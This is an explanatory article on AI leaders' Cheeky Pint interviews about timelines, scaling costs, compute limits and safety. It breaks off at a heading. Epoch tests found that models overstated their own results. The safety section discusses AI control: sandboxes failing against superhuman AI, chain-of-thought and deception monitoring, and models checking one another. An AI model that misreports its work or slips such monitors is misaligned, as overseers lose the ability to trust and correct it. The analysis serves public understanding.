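# John Collison's questions on AI timelines, safety and regulation on Cheeky Pint

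## John Collison, Cheeky Pint and the AI guests he has questioned

John Collison is an Irish businessman and the president of Stripe, an online payments company. He founded it with his older brother Patrick, who is its chief executive. Since June 2025 John has also hosted *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast that Stripe produces. Several of his guests run the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and he has asked them how fast the technology will advance, what could go wrong with it and what governments should do about it.

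John Collison's interviews are easy to confuse with his brother Patrick's. *Cheeky Pint* is John's show, though Patrick joined him in November 2025 to interview Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly. Patrick also interviews people elsewhere, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at Stripe's annual conference. Stripe posted that talk in May 2026 as *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026). John's own interview with Altman came out five months later.

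### The show

Stripe released a trailer on 16 June 2025 and the first two episodes on 18 June, according to the podcast's feed, Stripe's *Cheeky Pint* (2026). One episode was with Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, and the other with Susan Li, the chief financial officer of Meta. Host and guest talk over a drink. Thompson, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint*, says the recording takes place in a pub inside Stripe's offices. Episodes run from 22 minutes to nearly three hours, and by 10 November 2026 the numbering had reached 41, including an audio version of Stripe's annual letter.

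Most of the guests have nothing to do with AI laboratories. The autumn 2026 episodes on the show's page, Cheeky Pint (2026), include a Formula 1 team boss, an airline chief and the founder of a uranium enrichment company. In *A Cheeky Pint with John Collison*, Pieter Levels (writing as levelsio), an early guest who runs internet businesses alone, described his episode as a "beer-and-business chat". That description is about right, and many episodes pause partway through for a short chapter on a Stripe product, such as the 29 seconds on Stripe Atlas in the middle of Altman's episode.

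Because Cheeky Pint focuses on business, Collison asks about it first and at length. He began the August 2025 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, by saying he was excited to talk about "the Anthropic business". According to the transcript, they then discussed founding a company with a sibling, where the revenue comes from, which industries Anthropic would build products for, how many competitors will survive and whether a company ever recovers the cost of training a model. The chapter on safety begins 57 minutes into the episode, which lasts just under 63 minutes.

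The approach gets answers that a narrower interview about danger might have missed. Asked how the economics work, Amodei gave an example with invented round numbers that leaves out the cost of running the models for customers. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the lab spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, while a third model costs $10 billion. The company's annual losses grow from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion, yet each of the first two models earns twice what it cost to train. By this reasoning, a lab with a profitable model has grounds to spend ten times as much on the next one, which bears on how fast AI will advance. Amodei declined, however, to make "any specific claims" when Collison suggested that a model pays for itself in nine to twelve months.

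### The AI interviews

Nine episodes contain most of the show's discussion of AI. Their dates and lengths, in whole minutes, come from Stripe's feed and the show's page, except those for the Scott Wu and Sundar Pichai episodes, which come from the episode list in Play Podcasts' *Cheeky Pint* (2026).

| Date | Guest | Position | Second interviewer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Greg Brockman | Cofounder of OpenAI | None | 31 |
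| 6 August 2025 | Dario Amodei | CEO of Anthropic | None | 62 |
| 27 August 2025 | Scott Wu | CEO of Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer | None | 57 |
| 18 November 2025 | Satya Nadella | CEO of Microsoft | None | 78 |
| 5 February 2026 | Elon Musk | Founder of xAI, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Dwarkesh Patel | 166 |
| 26 February 2026 | Reiner Pope | CEO of MatX, which designs AI chips | None | 73 |
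| 10 March 2026 | Bret Taylor | Cofounder of Sierra, which sells AI agents, and chair of OpenAI's board | None | 101 |
| 7 April 2026 | Sundar Pichai | CEO of Google and Alphabet | Elad Gil | 69 |
| 29 October 2026 | Sam Altman | CEO of OpenAI | None | 53 |

Patel hosts his own podcast about AI, and Gil is a technology investor. In those two episodes, a question may have come from them rather than Collison.

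AI also comes up in Collison's episodes with Dmitri Dolgov of the driverless-car company Waymo, Mati Staniszewski of the voice company ElevenLabs and the investor Marc Andreessen. The show slowed down after April 2026. Judging by its episode numbers, it released at most two episodes between 27 April and 20 October. The two episodes after Altman's, on 3 and 10 November, were with Scott Nolan of the uranium company General Matter and Nik Storonsky of the banking company Revolut. Nolan's has a chapter on whether nuclear power can supply AI data centers, but neither episode fits the table's definition of an AI interview.

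All nine guests in the table lead or help govern companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on, and three of them hold posts at OpenAI. None is a regulator, an academic or a critic of the industry. This choice of guests probably limits what a listener can learn about risk more than the wording of any question does. The guests can explain how the labs think about danger and what they say they are doing about it, but each has a conflict of interest in judging whether that is enough.

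### Terms the guests use

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Speakers define it differently, and those differences alone can account for a disagreement about when it will arrive. Wu's episode has a chapter titled "I think we have AGI". Two months earlier, Brockman had described a five-level scale that OpenAI uses: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. He put the field "somewhere in level three". *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

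The *scaling hypothesis* is the claim that more computing power, more data and larger models will keep producing more capable AI. Brockman told Collison that OpenAI had not set out to prove it. The company's researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, first on 16 processor cores and then on 32. Brockman said it felt as if they doubled the computing power every week, and performance doubled with it.

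*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which a model receives a reward for good results. Amodei explained it to Collison by contrasting it with ordinary language-model training, in which the model learns by imitation to continue text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, which follows that stage, the model writes out its working, gives an answer and learns from whether the answer was good.

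*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. A system can be very capable but badly aligned, so guests who agree about scaling can still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Stripe's ties to its guests

Collison's ties to Brockman and OpenAI mean he is not a detached questioner. Brockman was Stripe's first engineer, according to the company's description of the episode, and in the interview he recalls that he and Collison stayed up all night to finish a connection to the card networks. In 2023 Stripe announced that it would handle payments for ChatGPT subscriptions, and in September 2025 Stripe and OpenAI released a standard for purchases that AI agents make on people's behalf.

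The wider AI industry has also helped push Stripe's revenue to $6.8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Harnesses AI Billing Deals to Diversify Payments Empire* (2026). News of Stripe's deal for OpenRouter, a service businesses use to choose among AI models, came in August 2026. PYMNTS's *Stripe’s OpenRouter Deal Turns AI Spend Into New Treasury Lever* (2026) put the price at $7 billion.

That same month Stripe took a public position on one of the questions its president puts to guests. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, reported on a letter to Stripe's investors. The term means the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee where it leads. Stripe dated its beginning to 1 January 2026, according to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026). Investors had already received the letter when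 Collison interviewed Altman in October.

Collison also has a personal financial stake in how AI develops. Patel, who later helped question Musk, said in his introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that both Collison brothers had made anchor investments in the former OpenAI researcher's new investment firm, which the episode's chapter list calls an "AGI hedge fund".

Stripe is also the presenting sponsor of Stratechery, a technology newsletter by Ben Thompson, who was a guest on the show in February 2026. Thompson (2026) announced the sponsorship on 21 October in *Presented by Stripe*, and appeared on *Cheeky Pint* six days later as second interviewer for the head of United Airlines.

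Collison's position at Stripe is an obvious reason to suspect that he softens his questions. When AI companies grow, more payments pass through Stripe, so he has little to gain from embarrassing Altman or Amodei. A guest who felt ambushed could also refuse to come back, perhaps with consequences beyond the podcast. The Brockman episode gives this suspicion some support, because the Cheeky Pint transcript contains no question about safety or catastrophic risk, although Brockman helps run OpenAI, whose stated purpose is to build AGI.

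The counterargument is that ties like these are why the guests come and why they relax. Musk stayed for nearly three hours. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) starts with Collison remarking that they are drinking the show's first IPA. A host who has built a large technology company can also follow a technical answer and notice when it falls short. When Collison asked Brockman whether power would hold AI back, for example, he rejected the first reply because permits and power plants do not grow as software does, rejected nuclear fusion as too far off, and kept going until Brockman granted that energy might well become the bottleneck.

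The last exchange of that episode supports both cases. Collison, an old friend of Brockman's, reminded him of a conversation in 2017, on the way to an event, in which Brockman had said that AGI was "two or three years" away. No outside journalist could have asked about that. Brockman joked about the lack of a recording and said that AI is surprising. Collison then let him off by suggesting an excuse, that Brockman had stopped setting targets based on outcomes.

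Going by the Brockman transcript, Collison is not a soft interviewer in general, since he presses his guest on engineering, money and dates, but he does not press him on danger. Stripe's interests could explain that, but so could the format, since a business podcast with no stake in AI might well cover the same topics in half an hour.

### How much time goes to risk

The published chapter times give a rough measure of how much of each episode covers AI safety. In Amodei's episode, the chapter "AI advancements vs. safety regulations" runs from 57:11 to 62:04, about 5 of 62 minutes (8 percent). "Alignment" takes about 23 of 166 minutes (14 percent) in Musk's episode, and "Sandboxing" takes about 7 of 53 minutes (13 percent) in Altman's. Sandboxing means running a model in a closed environment so that its actions cannot affect outside systems.

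None of the other six episodes in the table has a chapter title about safety. The closest is "Board drama", an eight-minute chapter in Taylor's episode about his time on the boards of OpenAI and Twitter. The three risk chapters take up about 35 of the roughly 690 minutes across all nine interviews, or 5 percent. Musk's "Alignment" chapter accounts for two thirds of those 35 minutes, and his is the only one of the three episodes with a second interviewer. Without the Musk episode, the share falls to about 2 percent.

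Other subjects get far more time. Altman and Collison spent 24 minutes on the chapters "Compute" and "Revenue per gigawatt", more than three times as long as they did on sandboxing. The Musk episode spends 36 minutes on management and 46 on putting AI chips in space.

Chapter titles are only a rough guide, because risk also comes up under other headings. Altman's episode opens with a chapter called "PHP week", about serious security holes that AI models found in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Counting that chapter raises Altman's figure from 13 percent to nearly 18. In Amodei's episode, the passage on defense contracts comes among the early business questions, three quarters of an hour before the chapter on safety. Collison asked only whether Amodei thought defense work was worthwhile, but Amodei volunteered a deep concern about governments abusing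 their authority at home.

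## How fast AI will advance and whether scaling will continue

Collison asked several guests from the AI industry what could slow the technology down. Brockman and Amodei think researchers will keep finding ways past each apparent limit. Pichai, Musk and Altman talked more about chips, memory and electricity. Others, including Nadella and Taylor, talked about how hard it is for large companies to use existing AI. Amodei belongs to two of these groups.

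### The case that the trend continues

In June 2025 Collison asked Brockman why AI for speech, images and text had all started working at once. Brockman credited deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on examples, and above all the enormous growth in computing power since 1940. He said that in 2012 such a network beat 40 years of hand-written rules at recognizing images. By 2014 the method also worked for translation, which a skeptic could still have insisted was impossible after the 2012 result.

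Collison then raised the data wall, the feared point at which developers run out of useful new text to train on. He said everyone had talked about it in 2023 and nobody did now, yet progress had not slowed. He asked whether people had been wrong or the wall was two years away. "It's basically all of these things," Brockman replied, according to Cheeky Pint's transcript.

Brockman explains AI's progress as a series of S-curves. Progress with any one method starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens. By then another method has begun to climb, though someone watching only the first would think the field was finished. The sum of enough of these curves, each taller than the last, looks like a smooth exponential. His recent examples were synthetic data, which models generate themselves, and reinforcement learning, which he called "a data production mechanism" because the model learns from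 its own attempts and so needs less new human text.

This is an argument from past experience. Overall progress stays smooth only if each new method arrives before the last one runs out, which isn't guaranteed. Collison compared AI progress to chip miniaturization, which people have repeatedly and wrongly declared over. Brockman answered that chips will eventually reach a limit, but he did not name one for AI.

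Two months later Amodei doubted that the data wall existed. He told Collison that reinforcement learning was an old idea. Google DeepMind had used it for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Amodei said the labs were now adding it to language models, and that "reasoning" was just a fancy name for the result.

Collison pressed Amodei with an objection from one of Patel's blog posts, which compared a model to a brilliant colleague who always seems to have started five minutes ago, because it never learns on the job. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Amodei replied that critics had been wrong before, when they said that models could manage grammar but not meaning, then that they could not write coherently at length, then that they could not reason. He added that a model already learns from its context, the text it can consider at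 one time. He suggested that developers could lengthen the context to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), train the model specifically to learn from it, or update the model's internal numbers during a conversation. He said only that such ideas "could perhaps" work.

When Amodei included new discoveries among the supposed walls, Collison interrupted to ask what AI had discovered. Amodei replied that discovery is a matter of degree, and that someone who thinks of putting a coaster under a wobbly table has made a small discovery. He said people want to believe in a fundamental wall, and compared this to vitalism, the 19th-century idea that living things are made of a different material from everything else.

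Vitalism may explain why some people doubt AI, but it doesn't rebut Patel's point, which was about one missing ability and when its consequences would show. Patel expected that by 2028 a person could forward all their emails and financial records to an AI and have it do their taxes. Amodei guessed 2026 or 2027, with accuracy as the main obstacle, so their forecasts were only a year or two apart.

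On AGI, Amodei said he would bet on "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, between August 2026 and August 2028. Brockman, whom Collison had just reminded of his failed 2017 guess, gave no date and said the field was close to "something pretty magical". Scott Wu went furthest, claiming later in August 2025 that "we have AGI". He was too early by the definition given earlier. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six newer models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them.

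### What Amodei's arithmetic requires

Continued scaling also needs someone to pay for it. Set out year by year, Amodei's invented example looks like this:

| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next one | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | $100 million loss |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million loss |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss |

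Suppose a lab spends C on training this year. Last year's model cost a tenth of C and earns twice its cost this year, so the lab loses four fifths of C. Even though each model is profitable, the lab keeps losing money until its training costs grow each year by a smaller factor than the multiple each model earns, which is two in this example.

The latest model also carries nearly all the risk. The first two make a combined profit of $1.1 billion, and the third costs $10 billion, so it must earn $8.9 billion before the lab breaks even. The lab ends up $11.1 billion ahead if the third model earns $20 billion and the lab then stops scaling, but it loses $8.9 billion if that model earns nothing.

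For the pattern to continue, ten times the spending must keep producing a much better model, and customers must pay about ten times as much for it. Amodei argued on Cheeky Pint that when a model goes from "a smart undergrad to a smart PhD student", a drug company will often value it about ten times as much. Anthropic's sales have fit this so far, rising from zero at the start of 2023 to $100 million in its first year of sales, $1 billion in the next, and more than $4 billion by the middle of 2025. The pattern also requires running costs to stay well below revenue and investors to be willing to fund a bigger loss each time.

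Distillation could also break the pattern. A rival trains a less expensive model on the outputs of a costly one, which could cut the time the original has to earn its money back. Altman discussed this on another podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, and 龙 reported his answer in Chinese in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman said distillation was not among his top ten worries, because a modest margin on trillions of dollars in revenue would pay for training. No company has revenue on that scale, so his argument depends on hoped-for growth. But he also recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI had feared its revenue would not keep up with its purchases of computing power, and that the industry's revenue then grew faster than anyone expected.

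Amodei described two ways the cycle could end. Spending might grow until models cannot get any larger, leaving a big and very profitable business. Or models might stop improving, in which case the lab would lose what it spent on its last model and return to its earlier scale. He did not say which he thought more likely.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Amodei's example leaves out whether a lab can buy ten times as much of everything. If each model costs ten times as much as the last, the models after a $10 billion one would cost $100 billion and then $1 trillion. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, planned to spend about $180 billion on all its data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, up from about $30 billion before the AI boom.

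In April 2026, Collison told Pichai that Google could not spend $400 billion even if it wanted to, because the memory and power did not exist. Pichai added that Google could not find enough electricians either. In Stripe's transcript, he names wafer starts, the number of silicon discs that chip factories begin processing, as a fundamental constraint. He worried about permits and public resistance to data centers, but thought electricity was "more solvable". He said the leading memory makers could not raise capacity dramatically in the short term, though he expected the shortage to ease later and to push companies to become much more efficient. Collison compared the shortage to losing the oil that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, because some buyers have to go without however high prices rise.

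Gil suggested that a chip shortage could keep the race close, since labs with similar shares of the supply cannot pull far ahead. Pichai called this reasonable, especially for running models. Better design can also partly make up for missing hardware. Pichai pointed to Gemma 4, a Google model that fits on a USB stick yet trails the best models by a surprisingly short time.

Reiner Pope's company, MatX, is betting on that. In its description of his episode, Stripe says current AI hardware is "hitting a wall", with a trade-off between latency (the time a user waits for an answer) and throughput (the total work a chip gets through). MatX wants to combine high-bandwidth memory, which holds a lot of data, with SRAM, which is faster but holds much less. It still needs the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips at scale, so it would have to queue for production even with a better design.

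Altman told Collison in October 2026 why demand for computing keeps growing, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), an edited translation on a Chinese business site. He said that a few years ago it was hard to usefully spend more than a dollar of computing on one problem. Then models learned to work through hard problems at length. Now a user can assign a team of AI agents to a task, or run 10,000 teams at once. Altman thinks the result is obvious when one company can spend $100,000 on a problem and its competitor can spend only $10,000. OpenAI is designing its own chips, building its own data centers and planning to use robots in their construction.

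He also expects to get about ten times more value from the same computing power each year. If he is right, a shortage of chips would slow the labs down without stopping them, because they would get more out of the chips they already own each year.

### Musk's data centers in orbit

Musk made the most specific forecast of any guest. On 5 February 2026 he told Collison and Patel that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months, "but probably closer to 30 months", which means between August 2028 and February 2029. When Collison asked about five years ahead, Musk predicted that SpaceX would by then be launching at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI capacity a year, more than the total on Earth. Patel put the world's existing total at 20 to 25 gigawatts.

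Musk said chip production was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was almost flat. He predicted that by the end of 2026, companies would have chips they could not switch on. He said a solar panel in orbit produces about five times as much power as one on the ground and needs no batteries because the sun never sets there.

Collison kept asking why Musk could not get enough power for data centers on Earth. When he asked about building private power plants beside them, Musk said xAI had done that, but turbine makers had sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast the blades and vanes. Collison also asked why Musk could not make solar panels and put them on private land in Texas or Nevada. Musk cited permits, import tariffs of several hundred percent and the time it takes to expand solar production, though Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards 100 gigawatts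 of cells a year.

Patel made most of the technical objections. He said energy is only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of owning a data center, and most of the rest is chips, which nobody can easily repair in orbit. Even free electricity would therefore save at most 15 percent, before counting launch costs. Musk replied that chips rarely fail once operators have weeded out the early defects on the ground. His stronger answer was that cheap electricity is no use to a company that cannot get enough of it. That is a good argument for eventually putting data centers in space, but a weaker one for space being the cheapest place for them by 2029.

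Musk said that a few bits flipped by radiation hardly matter in a model with trillions of parameters. He also said that running chips at a temperature 20 percent higher, in kelvin, would halve the mass of the radiators that cool them. This is consistent with the physics, since the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07.

The launch numbers are harder to believe. Patel calculated that launching 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or more than one an hour for a year. Musk thought 30 ships could do it if each flew every 30 hours. That comes to 8,760 flights a year, slightly fewer than Patel's figure, and SpaceX would need two or three times as many for the "few hundred gigawatts" in Musk's forecast.

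Chips are an even bigger problem. According to Stripe's transcript, Musk said a new chip factory takes five years to reach high-volume production and that he did not yet know how to build one. A factory begun on the day of the interview would reach high-volume production just as his five-year forecast period ended. He admitted that the project could "flounder in failure".

Coverage focused on the 36-month forecast. Patel's podcast used it as the episode title, and Fortune (2026) led its report with Musk's claim that AI would mostly move to space by the start of the next decade. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) answered the forecast with "No" and argued that flat electricity output is a policy choice that the United States could change. Pichai later told Collison that Google also had a small team working on data centers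 in space, but he spoke of a 20-year outlook.

Press coverage of the other episodes tended to focus on business. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, wrote about what Pichai's interview revealed about search and Google's spending, and the Chinese translation of Altman's interview had a headline about his dislike of charging by the token.

### Slow customers

Amodei told Collison that even if models stopped improving, companies would have years of work ahead to make use of them. He thought programmers adopted AI first because they are close to the people who build it and like trying new tools. At a bank or insurer with 100,000 employees, the chief executive may be convinced, but the staff have other jobs to do and are not experts in AI. Collison asked whether a typical large company was at 5 percent or 30 percent of the AI use it should have. Amodei said use could be 100 times greater, even with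 the models available then.

In one of his examples, the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to write a clinical study report, which normally takes nine weeks. Claude took five minutes, and a person then needed a few days to check the result. That is still a huge saving, but the human check now takes almost all the time, so a faster model would barely shorten the process.

Taylor argues that big companies struggle with AI because of how they are organized. They are "shipping their org charts", according to Cheeky Pint's description of his March 2026 episode, and the basic unit of AI productivity is a process rather than a person. Giving every employee an assistant may achieve little if work still waits in a queue between departments. Nadella's pitch for AI in companies is "all your data at your fingertips", but this is hard to deliver. Collison told Pichai that agents at a company like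 Stripe often cannot reach the data they need, and that someone has to rewrite the rules on who may see what. Pichai said Google had the same trouble, and had given its Search team the company's internal agent tool only the week before.

Stripe, Collison's company, says the singularity has begun, yet tokens account for only about 1 percent of its operating costs, a figure from the Altman interview that Parekh (2026) highlights in *AI*. Altman has become more cautious about adoption. He said in August 2026 that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly and had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He still copies and pastes between emails and to-do lists, although OpenAI makes an agent that could do it.

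Patel rejects this line of argument. A December 2025 audio essay, whose chapters are listed on Anghami's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, has a chapter titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope". There is a good case for his view. Companies hire people all the time without redesigning themselves, so if a model could do a whole job, they could take it on in much the same way. Slow adoption would then be evidence that the models still lack something.

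The guests' growth forecasts show how much AI progress could affect the economy. Amodei has talked about AI bringing economic growth of 10 percent a year. Pichai told Gil that an extra half a percentage point of growth would be a massive contribution for an economy the size of America's.

### How the answers have held up

Collison put his most testable question to Brockman in June 2025. Brockman's answer to critics who said that AI had not produced a single novel advance in mathematics or science was "Just wait." Collison asked how long AI would take to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carried a $1 million reward. Brockman said two to five years, meaning June 2027 at the earliest.

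Brockman was too cautious. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium problems. The proof was released seven months before the start of Brockman's range.

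Brockman had also told Collison to imagine a whole data center thinking about one problem. By October 2026, Altman could cite a similar effort, in which OpenAI had spent roughly $10 million on computing for a single proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had spent several hundred million dollars on mathematics overall. Altman bet that within a year of that proof, OpenAI could repeat it for a hundredth of the cost.

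Mathematics may make the models look more capable than they are in other fields, though, because a computer can check a proof, and reinforcement learning works best when good answers can be clearly told from bad ones. It is harder to know whether AI can speed up AI research itself. If it can, new S-curves may arrive sooner, even with the same number of chips. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the independent evaluator METR (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

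Models look less capable in Epoch AI's tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. In Epoch's November test on its own work, the newer models still tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

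These results are consistent with each other if AI now does much of the work of research while people still supply many of the best ideas. That makes Amodei's and Brockman's optimism look more justified than it did in 2025, and it has changed at least one doubter's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

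## How seriously the labs take safety and catastrophic risk

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the labs have less time to learn how to control what they build. Collison's guests disagree about what would keep very capable AI safe. Some would rely on the values a developer gives a model, some on spreading power among many models, and some on limits enforced from outside the lab. Altman, whom Collison questioned about this in October 2026, has argued for all three at various times.

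### Training models to hack

The AI models that found the security holes of "PHP week" were good at finding them partly because labs had trained them on security tasks with reinforcement learning (RL). Collison asked Altman, "In retrospect, was the cyber RL a mistake?" He compared the industry to a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, whose joke he summed up as "We urge you, to urge us to stop."

Altman said the sketch was funny because it was true. According to Cheeky Pint's transcript, he voiced the public's objection himself: "who asked for this? Why are you doing this?" He said his field had done a poor job of explaining why the technology's potential downsides are worth accepting. People, he said, hear that AI may cure cancer one day, and then that they will have no job and no control over their future. In 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, he adds that they also hear AI is so dangerous that only a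 surveillance state can keep them safe, which he considers a terrible sales pitch.

His remedy is to release AI gradually and put it in ordinary people's hands, although he says this is unpopular among people who work on AI safety. He does not want the public to live on a basic income while a few people in San Francisco decide everyone's future. He told Collison that a lab must make a model safe before releasing it, but that holding models back creates a large gap between what AI can do and what the public has used.

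Altman didn't answer Collison's question, which was about a decision to train models in a dangerous skill. He talked instead about how the industry had explained itself. A later answer contains a better defense, which is that the same skill helps defenders. On the first day of PHP week, some companies took their services offline for an hour, used OpenAI's models to find and fix security holes, and came back online. Altman said the day had gone much better than he had feared, though he would not declare victory. But a small business with an old website may have nobody who can do the same.

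Altman also helped to create the fear he complains about. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* makes this point about an earlier blog post in which he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a week of violence. In 2015 he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's public statement about the risk of extinction. He could fairly reply that a person can believe in both the danger and the benefits, and that the public has heard too little about the benefits, but explaining the benefits better would not reduce the danger he described.

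In an August 2026 interview that 虎嗅网 summarized, he defended gradual release, arguing that real use, accident reports and repeated correction make AI safer than laboratory tests can, and cited ChatGPT's billion users as proof. ChatGPT's record is good evidence about harms that show up early and that a company can fix, but much weaker evidence about a failure that first appears in a stronger model and that nobody can undo.

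### Why Altman doubts that a sandbox will hold

Collison told Altman he did not see why people at OpenAI and similar companies seemed pessimistic about sandboxing. He had assumed that with enough effort they could build a maximum-security prison for a model and let it work inside. Altman agreed that today's sandboxes could be much better, but asked whether Collison would trust one to contain an AI a million times smarter than the best human security experts.

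One reason for doubt is that security experts rely on the assumption that some attacks on a chip are too hard to be practical. Altman said many of them now worry that an AI could discover physics that people do not yet understand and use it to find new kinds of security holes.

Collison suggested using the models to help build the sandbox. In 虎嗅网's translation, Altman replied by describing a series of safeguards that each work for a while, starting with sandboxes. After that, developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and by checking the activity inside its network for signs of deception. Eventually, he said, they need to be very confident that the model is aligned, and in particular that it will always keep people in control of the future.

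This answer shows that Collison's proposal is circular. Once a model is better at security than any person, only another very capable model can design a sandbox that will hold it, and the developer has to trust that second model. If developers knew how to make a model that trustworthy, they would need the sandbox much less.

Collison's idea could still partly work. Developers could use a model they already trust to build the sandbox for a slightly stronger one, test that one thoroughly, and repeat, so they would never have to go straight to an AI a million times smarter than people. But the method depends on taking small steps, and a lab that races ahead would take larger ones. It also requires developers to be able to tell whether each new model deserves trust. In August 2025 Amodei told Collison that Anthropic was working on ways to see inside its models, but was not "anywhere close" to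 understanding them as a programmer understands source code.

### A trillion AIs instead of one

Collison then asked whether developers could give different models competing incentives so that the models would monitor one another. Altman called the idea promising, and it leads to the argument that gave the episode its title. Parekh quotes Altman as saying he would "much rather intuitively have a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than have one AI with an IQ of a trillion.

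Altman thinks human society is remarkably robust despite its flaws, because many people cooperate and keep each other in check. He argues that a single mind far beyond all others would escape those checks, but that AIs only slightly smarter than people could fit into society. He had worried that the technology was heading towards one centralized mind anyway. Teams of AI agents changed his view, because they suggest that developers can get more capable AI by having many models work together.

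Meta's leaders offer a similar hope. According to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, discussed why superintelligence "belongs in the hands of billions". Their October 2026 episode is the tenth long AI interview, following the nine listed earlier. It runs for more than two hours and has a chapter on why AI will not be winner-take-all, but no chapter with safety in its title.

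The weakest step is the comparison between AIs and people. People check each other because they have different interests, make different mistakes and have roughly equal abilities. A trillion copies of one OpenAI model might all make the same mistake. They would also outnumber people by more than 100 to one, so even if they kept each other in check, they might not do so for people's benefit. And if OpenAI owned the data centers they ran on, it would still hold most of the power.

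Developers could use models from several companies and give them opposing jobs, as Collison suggested. That would make shared mistakes less likely, though models trained on largely the same text may still share flaws. Altman expects teams of agents to behave differently from single models on safety, but he offered this as a guess and a reason for more research.

Parekh, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomed the argument. He had written in 2024 that among billions of AIs, the chance of one taking over the world would be "as remote as any one human taking over the world". But unlike a person, a program can make a million copies of itself overnight.

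The argument also doesn't explain what would stop a company from building the single superintelligence anyway. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A world of many AIs lasts only if nobody is both able and willing to do that.

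### Giving a model good values

Musk puts more weight on an AI's values. Since launching xAI in 2023, he has argued that developers should build AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe. He reasons that such an AI would want humanity to survive because people make the world more interesting.

Curiosity about people seems a poor substitute for concern for them. Scientists find mice interesting and keep them in cages. Someone defending Musk could say that a curious AI would leave people alone because free people do more surprising things than captives, but that reason would disappear as soon as the AI found something more interesting to do with the planet. Seeking the truth doesn't help either, since an AI could know every fact about people and still not care what happened to them.

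Developers also have to get their chosen values into the model. OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, in the same week as Altman's interview. The new version centers on faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. Parekh notes that, in the document, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the rules. This is a serious problem for Altman as well as Musk, because Altman's last safeguard is confidence that the model is aligned.

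In making the case for Anthropic, Amodei told Collison that he had seen how some other companies were run and, given the gravity of what they were building, worried that "the people and the motivations were maybe not the best ones". He thought at least one company with "a strong compass" could influence the rest. A safety-minded lab also adds a competitor to the race, but Amodei argued that there would be a number of companies in the field anyway.

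### Limits from outside

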